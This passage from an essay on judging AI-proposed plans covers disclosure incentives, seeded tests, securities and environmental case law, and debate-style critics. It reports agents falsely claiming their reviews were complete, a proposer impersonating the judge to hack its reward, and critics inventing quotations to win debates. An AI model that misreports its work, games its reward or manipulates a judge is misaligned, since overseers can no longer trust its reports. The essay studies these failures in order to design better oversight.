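Control over disclosure can also affect which plan a proposer chooses. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2017) compares a project that certainly yields 4 with one that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability. An observer can't see which project the agent chose, and the agent cares only about the observer's estimate of the result. Suppose the observer expects the safe project, and the agent has a 50% chance of getting proof of the result before the observer makes an estimate.

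If the agent secretly chooses the risky project, it can reveal a 6 and hide a 0. The observer's estimate then averages 4.5, although the project is worth 3. An observer who understands this incentive will expect the risky project, so the agent ends up with 3 instead of 4. Weak disclosure rules could similarly encourage proposers to choose wells with uncertain side effects over leak repairs. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that this bias disappears when an opponent is as likely as the agent to have evidence it can disclose, which is one argument for adding a critic.

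### How a disclosure requirement can backfire

A requirement to report everything would produce far too much text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final reports of coding agents with logs from thousands of real sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. The rate was about the same in sessions that later needed human correction, so brevity by itself was not a sign of trouble. The exact rate is uncertain because a language model did part of the matching between reports and logs.

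Limiting the length of a disclosure also lets its writer report only the most favorable facts. Milgrom shows this with a salesman whose buyer can take in only some of the facts. The buyer responds by assuming that every missing fact is no better than the worst one reported. A judge may not make that assumption, so item 7 puts the largest losses first.

A proposer can also complete a checklist without disclosing the important effects. They may write "groundwater levels may vary" in the box for groundwater, or report the water level accurately and leave out that the water will turn salty. Stricter penalties for inaccurate answers won't necessarily help. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender whose available language can't fully express what it knows. In the model, stronger enforcement makes the sender's messages less biased, but the sender also passes on more of the errors caused by the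 language itself. This is a reason for the utility to give the proposer space to explain effects that don't fit the form.

Rewarding disclosure is risky too. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 points for every risk a proposal reports. Plan B's proposer could disclose the farms and invent 20 other risks, earning 10.5 points and raising the plan's score from −4 to 6.5. But if the judge instead deducts the full size of every reported risk regardless of its probability, a careful proposer loses 10 points for mentioning a 1% chance of losing 10, and learns not to mention such risks.

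The judge should instead deduct each effect's probability times its size and give no points for disclosure itself. A proposer who invents risks then loses points. But Plan B still loses 13 points if the proposer discloses the farms, so the proposer needs some other reason to disclose them.

### Planting side effects that the designer knows about

The designer can test disclosure with seeded cases, each containing a planted side effect. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used this method on agents reviewing collections of files, for example in a security audit. Before running the agents, the researchers listed every planted defect and the lines needed to find it. They checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, that it no longer did so once they removed the defect, and that finding the defect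 required all of those files.

Twelve models produced 1,140 reviews. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it, but 68% of the reviews still missed at least one file. The agents had instructions to explain the scope of their review, but in 53% of the incomplete reviews the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap.

| Review | Share of planted defects missed |
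|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32% |
| Incomplete, and said so | 77% |
| Incomplete, without mentioning the gap | 42% |
| Incomplete, but claimed to be complete | 58% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. This supports item 6 of the utility's requirement, because the designer can check a claim about which documents the proposer read against its activity log. But that check is limited, since agents that covered every file still missed about a third of the defects.

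Agents reported 83% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, and only 2% of the others. For about four-fifths of the missed defects, the agent had not read all the evidence, so incomplete reading was a bigger problem than failing to report what the agent had read. But these agents had no reason to hide the defects, while a proposer competing for approval does. Smyth and colleagues also designed the files to be demanding, mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, so the rates may not carry over to other work.

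For plans, a designer could write documents for an imaginary town where new wells would draw salt water into the farms' supply, and an otherwise identical version where they wouldn't. Omissions in the first version would show how often the proposer misses or hides the harm, and warnings about salt in the second would show how often it invents one. Running both versions with and without competition for the judge's approval would show whether competition makes omissions more common.

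If the proposer doesn't mention the salt, the designer can give the same model only the relevant documents in a separate session and ask what the wells would do to the farms. A correct answer shows that the model could have worked out the harm, but not that it did so while writing the plan.

Even if the proposer discloses the planted effect in 30 out of 30 cases, its true omission rate on similar cases could be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. The result is also weak evidence about other kinds of effects, and the designer can't plant an effect that nobody has thought of. If the designer uses seeded cases in training, some kinds of effects should stay out of the training set, because the proposer may learn to disclose only the kinds it has seen.

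### Penalizing omissions that come to light later

A penalty for omissions found after approval could give Plan B's proposer a reason to disclose the farms. Hiding them gains 13 points, so if an audit has a 10% chance of finding the omission, the penalty has to exceed 130 points. If the chance is 50%, it has to exceed 26. Groundwater damage may take years to appear, and by then the utility may have replaced the model.

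The penalty also has to be able to affect how later drafts are produced. It can change a model's behavior through later training, or give a supplier a financial reason to improve its product. With best-of-N selection from a fixed model, a later penalty doesn't change the drafts, and the judge will keep picking the ones that leave out the farms.

The designer must also decide which omissions to penalize. If the penalty covers only effects the proposer knew about, the proposer has a reason not to look for others, but penalizing every missed effect encourages it to list everything that could conceivably happen. A reasonable compromise is to penalize the omission of any effect that the required documents would have revealed, whether or not the proposer read them. The utility could then penalize Plan B's proposer for ignoring the well register, but not for missing a farm whose well nobody had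 registered.

An omission discovered later proves that the disclosure was incomplete, but not that the proposer concealed anything. A clean record is useful only if somebody has looked for omissions. If the utility never measures the water under the farms, Plan B's proposer will keep a clean record no matter how much water the farms lose.

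## What securities law and environmental review teach about omissions

Securities law governs what companies must tell people who vote on a merger or buy shares. Environmental law governs what a government agency must investigate and publish before it approves a project such as a dam or a railroad. Courts in both fields have had to decide which omissions matter, even though no reader can confirm that a disclosure is complete.

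### Which omitted facts count

The main American test for omissions comes from a dispute over a written proposal. In 1969 National Industries owned 34% of another company, TSC. TSC's board proposed to sell all its assets to National in exchange for National's stock and warrants (rights to buy more stock later at a fixed price). The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a statement recommending the deal, which went through. A shareholder called Northway sued over what the statement had left out.

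In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court called an omitted fact material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder who is choosing how to vote. The fact need not be one that would have changed the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. An appeals court had held that the companies in the case should have disclosed every fact a reasonable shareholder "might consider important." The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too low because it feared that managers would protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivia.

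Suppose, in the invented water example, that the farms lose 2 under Plan B instead of 13. Plan B is then worth 7 and still beats Plan A, so leaving out the farms doesn't change the decision. The omission would probably still be material, because a reasonable judge would want to know that the farms' loss is more than a fifth of the utility's gain. If the designer penalized only omissions that changed a decision, this one would go unpunished, and the proposer could repeat it against a rival plan worth 8, where it would change the decision.

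The "total mix" explains why some of Northway's complaints failed. The statement hadn't mentioned that National's president also chaired TSC's board, but the Supreme Court didn't find that fact obviously important because the statement did report National's 34% stake and its five nominees among TSC's ten directors. If those two facts had been missing, the Court would have found the statement misleading without a trial. Similarly, a proposer's silence about the farms matters less if the judge already has the well register and the geological survey.

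The statement said that an investment bank thought the deal was fair, partly because TSC's shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over the market price. Another complaint was that the statement didn't mention that the bank had valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, although they were trading at $5.25. The size of the premium depended heavily on that valuation and on the date of the other prices.

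| Assumptions | Premium on a TSC common share |
|---|---|
| Warrants at $5.25, November prices (what a reader would calculate) | 22% |
| Warrants at $3.50, November prices (the appeals court's figure) | 2% |
| Warrants at $3.50, October prices (the companies' figure) | 14% |

The Court left for trial the question of whether the difference had misled anyone. A figure such as Plan B's "net benefit of 9" can hide the same kind of choice, so the proposer should have to state the assumptions behind every total.

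A designer can turn the materiality test into a measurement by adding the missing fact to the description and having the judge rate it again. With the farms included, Plan B's rating falls from 9 to −4. A large fall shows that the fact matters to this judge, but a small one doesn't show that the fact is unimportant, because a judge can notice a serious problem and still rate it favorably, as Wahi's code-reviewing judge did when it praised a serious defect. The legal test is what a reasonable reader would think, which may differ from what the judge thinks, so informed people need to check a sample of the results.

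### Effects that may never happen

Many side effects are only possibilities. *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a company, Basic, whose officers had been discussing a merger since 1976. In 1977 and 1978 Basic publicly denied that it was negotiating or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its stock. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and people who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the companies agree on price and structure.

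The Supreme Court rejected that cutoff. It held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Suppose Basic's stock was trading at $20 (an invented price) and the merger had a 20% chance of succeeding. The talks would be worth 0.2 × ($46 − $20) = $5.20 a share, or 26% of the price. A seller would want to know about them even though the merger would probably fail. If the chance were 1%, the talks would be worth only $0.26 a share.

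The invented utility's requirement follows the same reasoning, covering effects whose probability times size is at least 0.2. But the Court declined to set a numerical threshold. It cited an advisory committee's view that materiality is a matter of judgment and cannot be reduced to a numerical formula. It also warned that a rule based on any single fact will cover too much or too little.

Selection among proposers is another reason to be cautious about a numerical threshold. Suppose drafts must report any expected loss above 0.2, and the farms might lose 13. A proposer who estimates the chance of that loss at 1.5% gets an expected loss of 0.195 and can leave the farms out. A utility that judges hundreds of drafts still needs a number to hold them all to the same standard, but it can treat the number as a minimum requirement. The proposer would then have to report every effect above 0.2 and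 any smaller effect that a reasonable judge would consider important.

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug manufacturer argued that reports of harm from its product were immaterial unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. The Court rejected this cutoff too, as the law firm Proskauer explains, and again applied the "total mix" test. Likewise, the utility should not let a proposer omit reports that three farm wells ran dry just because three wells are too few for a statistical test.

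Insiders' actions can also show that a fact was important. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court accepted that insiders' trades on undisclosed news can be evidence that the news was material. An AI proposer's activity log can provide similar evidence, for example if it shows that the AI moved a well after reading about the farms.

### Opinions without a basis

Most of what a proposer writes about the future is opinion. *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) deals with opinions in a registration statement, the document a company must file before it sells securities to the public. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued the company for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued over its statement about the contracts.

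The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead, because readers assume that it has a reasonable basis. If a company writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, an investor may have grounds to complain. The company may still leave out some contrary evidence. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company doesn't have to disclose the junior lawyer's doubts, even if he later proves to be right.

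"We believe the wells will not harm the neighbors" would therefore be misleading if the proposer had never opened the well register or had read a survey with evidence of harm. This supports making the proposer list the documents it read and the questions it didn't investigate. The Supreme Court also observed that readers infer more research from a more specific opinion. A language model can produce a specific figure without doing any research, so a judge should check what the figure is based on instead of assuming from its precision that it has a basis.

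Omnicare's example of the junior lawyer is a poor guide for plans. Suppose the utility obtains seven equally reliable forecasts, six predicting no harm to the farms and one predicting a loss of 13. The expected loss is 13/7, or about 1.9, far above the utility's limit of 0.2. A summary that reported only the majority view might not be misleading under Omnicare's rule, but it would omit a forecast the judge needs.

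### Half-truths and silence

A company can also say nothing about a subject. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of about 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its stock fell 41%.

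Moab Partners, an investor in Macquarie Infrastructure, sued the company under Rule 10b-5(b), a general ban on misleading statements. Moab argued that Macquarie had violated another regulation, Item 303, which requires companies to report known trends likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is an accurate statement that leaves out a critical qualification. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

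Silence can still be illegal when some other rule creates a duty to speak.

| Duty | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 | A registration statement must contain everything the regulations list. Buyers can sue over a material omission without proving intent. |
| Item 303 | Companies must report known trends in their periodic filings. The Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce this even when private investors can't. |
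| Proxy rules | Anyone asking shareholders for their votes must supply listed information, such as a recent change of control. |
| Insiders' duty | People with a duty to shareholders must disclose material inside information or refrain from trading on it. |

A rule for AI proposers that banned only half-truths would have the same gap as Rule 10b-5(b). "Four new wells will secure the town's water, for a net benefit of 9" would break the rule, because the farms' loss contradicts the claim about net benefit. "Four new wells will supply 3,000 cubic meters a day" might not, because it makes a claim only about supply. Selection would favor drafts that claim less, and the judge would still learn nothing about the farms. Besides the ban, the designer needs a list of subjects that every proposal must cover.

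The line between half-truth and silence also remains unclear. The law firm Kramer Levin, in *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split*, notes that the Court gave no guidance on what counts as a statement or when a half-truth misleads. A designer can avoid much of this argument by making the proposer answer every item on the form, with "none" if it expects no effect, so that a false "none" is a plain misstatement.

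Requiring an answer also prevents a proposer from avoiding the question with "no comment," which the Court generally treats as silence. In Basic's case, the Court acknowledged that "no comment" could amount to an admission if companies truthfully denied merger rumors whenever there were no talks. This is the economists' unraveling argument again, which depends on honest companies speaking up.

### An informed decision, not a good one

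The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 applies to the federal government's own proposals and to private projects that need federal approval. If a project will significantly affect the environment, the responsible agency must write an environmental impact statement. Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* (2025) describes the core of the statement as the reasonably foreseeable significant effects and the technically and economically feasible alternatives. The Act also requires the agency to examine the effects of doing nothing and to identify any federal resources the project would irreversibly commit.

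From 1986 until 2025, government-wide regulations required agencies to obtain any missing information that was essential to choosing between alternatives, unless the cost was unreasonable. If they couldn't get it, they had to say that it was missing, explain why it mattered and summarize the credible evidence they had. They also had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the evidence for them was more than conjecture. An AI proposer should do the same when it writes "unknown," because the judge can't tell from that word alone how much the gap matters.

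However, the Act doesn't require the agency to choose the least harmful alternative. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court said that it prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." The case concerned a permit for a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. An appeals court had demanded a complete plan for reducing the resort's environmental harm, but the Supreme Court reversed, holding that a reasonably full discussion of such measures was enough. It added that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the resort to eliminate the whole local herd of mule deer, as long as it had followed the required procedure.

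The invented utility could therefore disclose that the farms would lose 13 under Plan B, choose Plan B anyway, and satisfy a rule of this kind. Disclosure helps only if the decision-maker gives the farms' loss its proper weight.

### How far the review has to look

In 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed what these reviews have to cover. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railroad, mainly to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved the line after studying its effects in a statement of about 3,600 pages. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the dispute was over the line's possible indirect effects, from more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court had held that the Board should have analyzed them more fully.

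The Supreme Court reversed this 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, holding that the Board didn't have to study the effects of other projects separate in time or place. The other main holding, according to Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*, is that courts must accept an agency's choices about scope, alternatives and detail if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness." Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* adds that an agency needn't analyze effects it has no authority to prevent, and that an inadequate review doesn't always cancel the approval. Lawyers disagree about how much of this is new. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) describes the decision as possibly clarifying the standards, modifying them or announcing entirely new ones.

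Congress amended the Act in 2023 to limit most statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, not counting appendices. In April 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the government-wide regulations, including the one on missing information. That left agencies with the Act and their own procedures. Several have since dropped the general duty to publish a draft for public comment, but the Act still requires an agency to ask for comments when it announces that it will prepare a statement.

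A year before the American decision, the UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a case about oil wells in Surrey, *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). The developer's environmental statement included about 140,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases from the site itself but left out the more than 10 million tonnes that would come from burning the oil. The court held, by three votes to two, that the county council had acted unlawfully by granting permission without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. Everyone in the case agreed that the oil would inevitably be burned, and British regulations expressly cover indirect effects. As in the United States, the council could still have approved the wells after a proper assessment.

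Both cases involved oil but raised different legal questions. The American Board had no control over drilling, and nobody could say exactly which wells would be drilled because of the railroad. The British majority stressed that the oil was certain to be burned and that the emissions were easy to calculate. It contrasted oil with a product such as steel, whose eventual uses may be too varied to assess.

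Neither case gives a designer a good boundary for what a proposer should report. Suppose Plan B's extra water has a 60% chance of leading a developer to build houses whose runoff would cause the river's users a loss of 5. An agency following the American decision could probably leave this out, because the houses are someone else's project. The British decision doesn't settle whether to report it, because the houses aren't certain. But the expected loss of 3 follows from the plan, so it belongs in the plan's real value. The utility's limit on probability times size would include it, and would also keep the disclosure from growing without end, one of the main worries behind the American decision.

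The U.S. Supreme Court's deference to agencies is an even worse model for a judge of AI proposals. An agency has expertise and answers to elected officials, whereas an AI proposer may have the expertise but is rewarded in selection for finding a respectable reason to stop its analysis at the utility's boundary.

### What audits of impact statements found

An environmental impact statement can meet every legal requirement and still forecast badly. In *The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements* (1987), the political scientist Paul Culhane compared 239 forecasts from 29 statements with what happened. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts gave a number. Only about 30% were clearly close to the real effect, but few were clearly wrong, largely because so many were too vague to be proved wrong.

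Ralf Buckley's *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (1991) examined predictions that were specific enough to test. Buckley scored each by the ratio between the predicted and actual effect, so that a perfect prediction scored 100%. The average score was 44%. It was 33% for predictions where the actual effect was worse than predicted and 53% for the rest.

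Errors of that size could easily reverse a decision. If Plan B's disclosure put the farms' loss at 4 and the real loss was 12, the prediction would score 33%, and the plan would look worth 5 when it was worth −3. Buckley could audit only predictions whose outcomes somebody had later measured, and both studies are decades old, so a current forecaster may do better or worse. The studies still suggest that a designer should demand numbers and then check them, because a vague prediction such as "minor effects on groundwater" can hardly ever be proved wrong.

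### Alternatives and comments from outside

Requiring a proposer to describe alternatives is useful only if the proposer can't exclude them by defining the plan's purpose too narrowly. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), a federal appeals court considered a plan for a reservoir to supply the city of Marion, Illinois, and a neighboring water district. The Corps had defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it never examined supplying them from separate sources. The court ruled that this purpose was too narrow.

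An AI proposer could do the same to the invented utility. If it describes the goal as "adding new sources of supply," leak repair no longer counts as an alternative. So the utility should write the goal itself, for example "enough water for the town in a dry summer," before it asks for plans. The proposer may also describe the alternatives unfairly, since it gains if doing nothing sounds disastrous. The judge should get forecasts for the main alternatives from another source.

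Outside comment brings in people who know things the agency doesn't. In the ski-resort case, for instance, state wildlife officials raised the danger to the deer herd. Questioning by another AI model may also help, but it is a separate safeguard, because neighbors know local facts that models may not, such as the existence of a farmer's unregistered well.

The utility could send the winning plan to everyone within ten kilometers before approving it. It should send the list of actions and the map rather than the proposer's description, which selection has already shaped to sound harmless. This won't reach future residents or protect wildlife, and the utility will have to check the comments, since some will come from people with their own interests, such as a rival water supplier. But consulting people this way costs little compared with drilling.

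Legal scholars have borrowed from environmental review to regulate AI. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), Andrew Selbst proposed requiring police departments to publish "algorithmic impact statements" before adopting predictive software. The statements would compare the effectiveness and possible discriminatory effects of the available options. The AI Now Institute, a research group, proposed a similar process for public agencies in 2018, with public comment and a way to challenge inadequate assessments. In 2021 Selbst warned that companies hold most of the relevant information and may turn such assessments into a compliance exercise.

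The comparison is only partial, because those proposals ask people to disclose the effects of an AI system, while here an AI system discloses the effects of a plan. Selbst's warning applies even more strongly here, because the system proposing the plan supplies much of the information, and selection rewards it for meeting the requirement in form only.

### What the law relies on that a judge lacks

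Securities law discourages omissions partly through the threat of lawsuits. A company's directors can lose money and their reputations if a material omission comes to light, so they have a reason to disclose bad news before anyone asks. A language model has no money to lose, and a penalty changes its later drafts only if somebody retrains or replaces it.

Liability is an imperfect incentive even for companies. Northway sued in December 1969, the day before the shareholders' meeting. The Supreme Court didn't settle which test applied until June 1976, and it then sent the case back for more proceedings. The people who wrote a misleading statement also don't always pay the judgment. Justice Byron White, dissenting in part in Basic's case, expected that innocent investors would often bear the cost of large judgments.

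Section 11's treatment of intent does suit AI proposers. A company can be liable for a material omission in its registration statement whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. The utility could put a similar rule in its supplier's contract, making the supplier pay for every omission that the utility's penalty covers. The utility then wouldn't have to prove what information the model had about effects on the farms. The supplier would have a reason to train the model to disclose such effects, as long as it expects to still be in business when the damage appears.

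The law also relies on independent people who can force a review. ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) records that environmental groups and a Colorado county challenged the railroad. They lost, but the Board had to defend its statement in court. If a language model approves Plan B inside the utility, the farmers may not hear of it until the drilling starts. They might be able to sue for damages, but by then the water table could be falling.

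The designer has to create that right deliberately. For example, anyone with a well nearby could be entitled to see the plan and have drilling postponed until the utility answers a specific objection. Since an inadequate federal review doesn't always cancel an approval, the utility could also adopt a stricter rule of withdrawing approval whenever someone finds a material omission before work begins. To keep opponents from stalling every plan, it could require each objection to name the missing effect and give some evidence for it, much as Omnicare's investors had to identify the specific facts the company had omitted.

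## Using critics and cross-examination to find undisclosed side effects

A neighbor who objects to a plan has to name the effect it leaves out. The utility can give the same job to a critic, a model it rewards for showing the judge what is wrong with a proposal or missing from it. The procedure has up to four steps:

1. The proposer submits its plan and description.
2. The critic, which earns more the lower the judge's rating is, attacks them.
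3. The proposer may answer.
4. The judge reads the exchange and rates the plan.

In cross-examination, the critic questions separate copies of the proposer that can't see each other's replies, and the judge compares the answers. In the invented water example, the critic could ask one copy how much the wells will pump in August to meet the town's demand, and another which August pumping rate it used to estimate the effect on the water table. If the answers are 3,000 and 1,000 cubic meters a day, at least one of the proposer's claims depends on a wrong number. Matching answers prove much less, because every copy may have overlooked the farms.

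Let J(d, c) be the judge's rating of description d after reading critique c. Selection picks the description with the highest worst-case rating, min J(d, c) over all critiques. Without a critic, Plan B beats Plan A by 9 to 6. A critique that names the farms lowers Plan B to −4, so Plan A wins. But if a critic falsely claims that repairing leaks would cause a loss of 11 and the judge believes it, Plan A falls to −5 and Plan B wins again.

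### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," and they say only experiments can show where this holds.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two systems debate where someone should go on vacation. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each system brings up a fact the judge hadn't considered because doing so helps it win.

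A debate can be short even if the full argument is enormous. Suppose one debater states how many primes lie below some huge number. The judge can't count them, but the debater also has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half's count is wrong too, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. With perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power could settle any problem in a large class called PSPACE, far more than it could by checking answers directly.

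Questions about plans are less clear-cut than questions about prime numbers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that on practical questions, such as which of two immigration policies is better for society, a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer.

### Why omissions are harder to show than errors

If a description contains a false sentence, the critic can quote it and the judge can check it. To expose an omission, the critic has to find a fact outside the text without a sentence in the description to guide the search, then show that the fact is true, connect it to the plan, and show that it matters.

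The critic does have an easier job than a judge trying to confirm that a disclosure is complete, because it needs only one counterexample.

The judge also has to be able to trust the counterexample. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. A critic's claim that a farm pumps from the same aquifer is also useless unless the judge can look it up.

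A critic may also stop after one good objection. If naming the farms is enough to defeat Plan B, the critic gains nothing by mentioning the river. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes the related point that a debate can reach a correct verdict while the debaters still choose which true claims the judge hears. The utility should therefore run the critic again after every revision, because a revised Plan B might spare the farms and still drain the river.

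### Training a proposer against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment at Google DeepMind on whether a critic can protect a judge during training. The experiment used competition-style math problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward.

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge, which they left unchanged. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model was then judging a stronger one.

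The same model learned to write solutions as the proposer and to critique them as the critic. Each critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favored the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
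|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 0.726 |
| Judge with a critic | 0.747 |
| Answer key | 0.773 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but that is only two percentage points of accuracy. The critic made a more important difference after accuracy peaked. Without it, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This is very useful because a designer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, and so can't tell when to stop.

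Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer trained with a critic didn't develop these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

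Kenton and colleagues compared three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with the answer key. When they added the critic, they cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions, so slower learning could account for some of the delay in reward hacking. A test with a deliberately weakened judge gives further evidence that critics help. Adding a critic kept the judge more reliable, and letting the proposer reply helped again. But every problem had a single correct answer, and the researchers caution that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on questions of value.

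### Critics that learn to bluff

Training did not make the critics in this experiment honest. The researchers told them to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did. But they received more reward when the judge voted against the proposer, and by late in training they rarely conceded that a solution was correct. They pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. The reward also outweighed the proposer's instructions. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it learned to solve the problems anyway.

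With the weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think critics trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept critics from explaining subtle errors. A critic of Plan B could name the farms in 150 words but might struggle to explain complicated geology.

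Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment by Lennie Wells and others, who trained proposers and critics on easier math problems. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then called it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A designer can prevent that trick by giving the proposer the last word or having both sides submit their final statements at once.

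Unfair critics may be tolerable if the designer only wants to train a better proposer, since a sound solution can still score higher than a flawed one. They are more dangerous when the utility uses the ratings to choose between two plans, because a false accusation against Plan A can get Plan B approved.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, even before anyone trained them in this way.

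One remedy is to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this using an answer key, but the critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for telling right solutions from wrong ones, it learned to do this reasonably well. So the critic could recognize errors but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

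### When a critique improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues tested critics without training them. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, another copy of the model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its own solution without a critic. The judge's score averages how well it identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones.

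| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in judge's score from adding a critic (points) | Correct verdicts the judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

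In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge checked what the critic said, and its false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objection instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues call this pattern a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. The gain in the first row also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

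One critique was enough in these tests. In the successful pairings, further argument between the two sides left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. These untrained critics mostly erred by accepting wrong answers rather than by inventing flaws, so proposers had few false accusations to answer. A reply is probably more valuable against a critic that has learned to invent flaws.

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied critics under best-of-N selection in 2026. For each of 28 questions, it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. On programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval without a critic raised the ratings but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this effect. Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped further on programming problems and puzzles but lowered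 accuracy on formal proofs.

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference to accuracy. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn did no better than runs without a critic. The difference may be because selecting from ten or twenty solutions exposes few of a fixed critic's weaknesses, while long training gives the proposer many chances to learn them. Arcadia Alignment also cautions that its method can't detect small benefits from stronger critics.

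### Errors that nobody can locate

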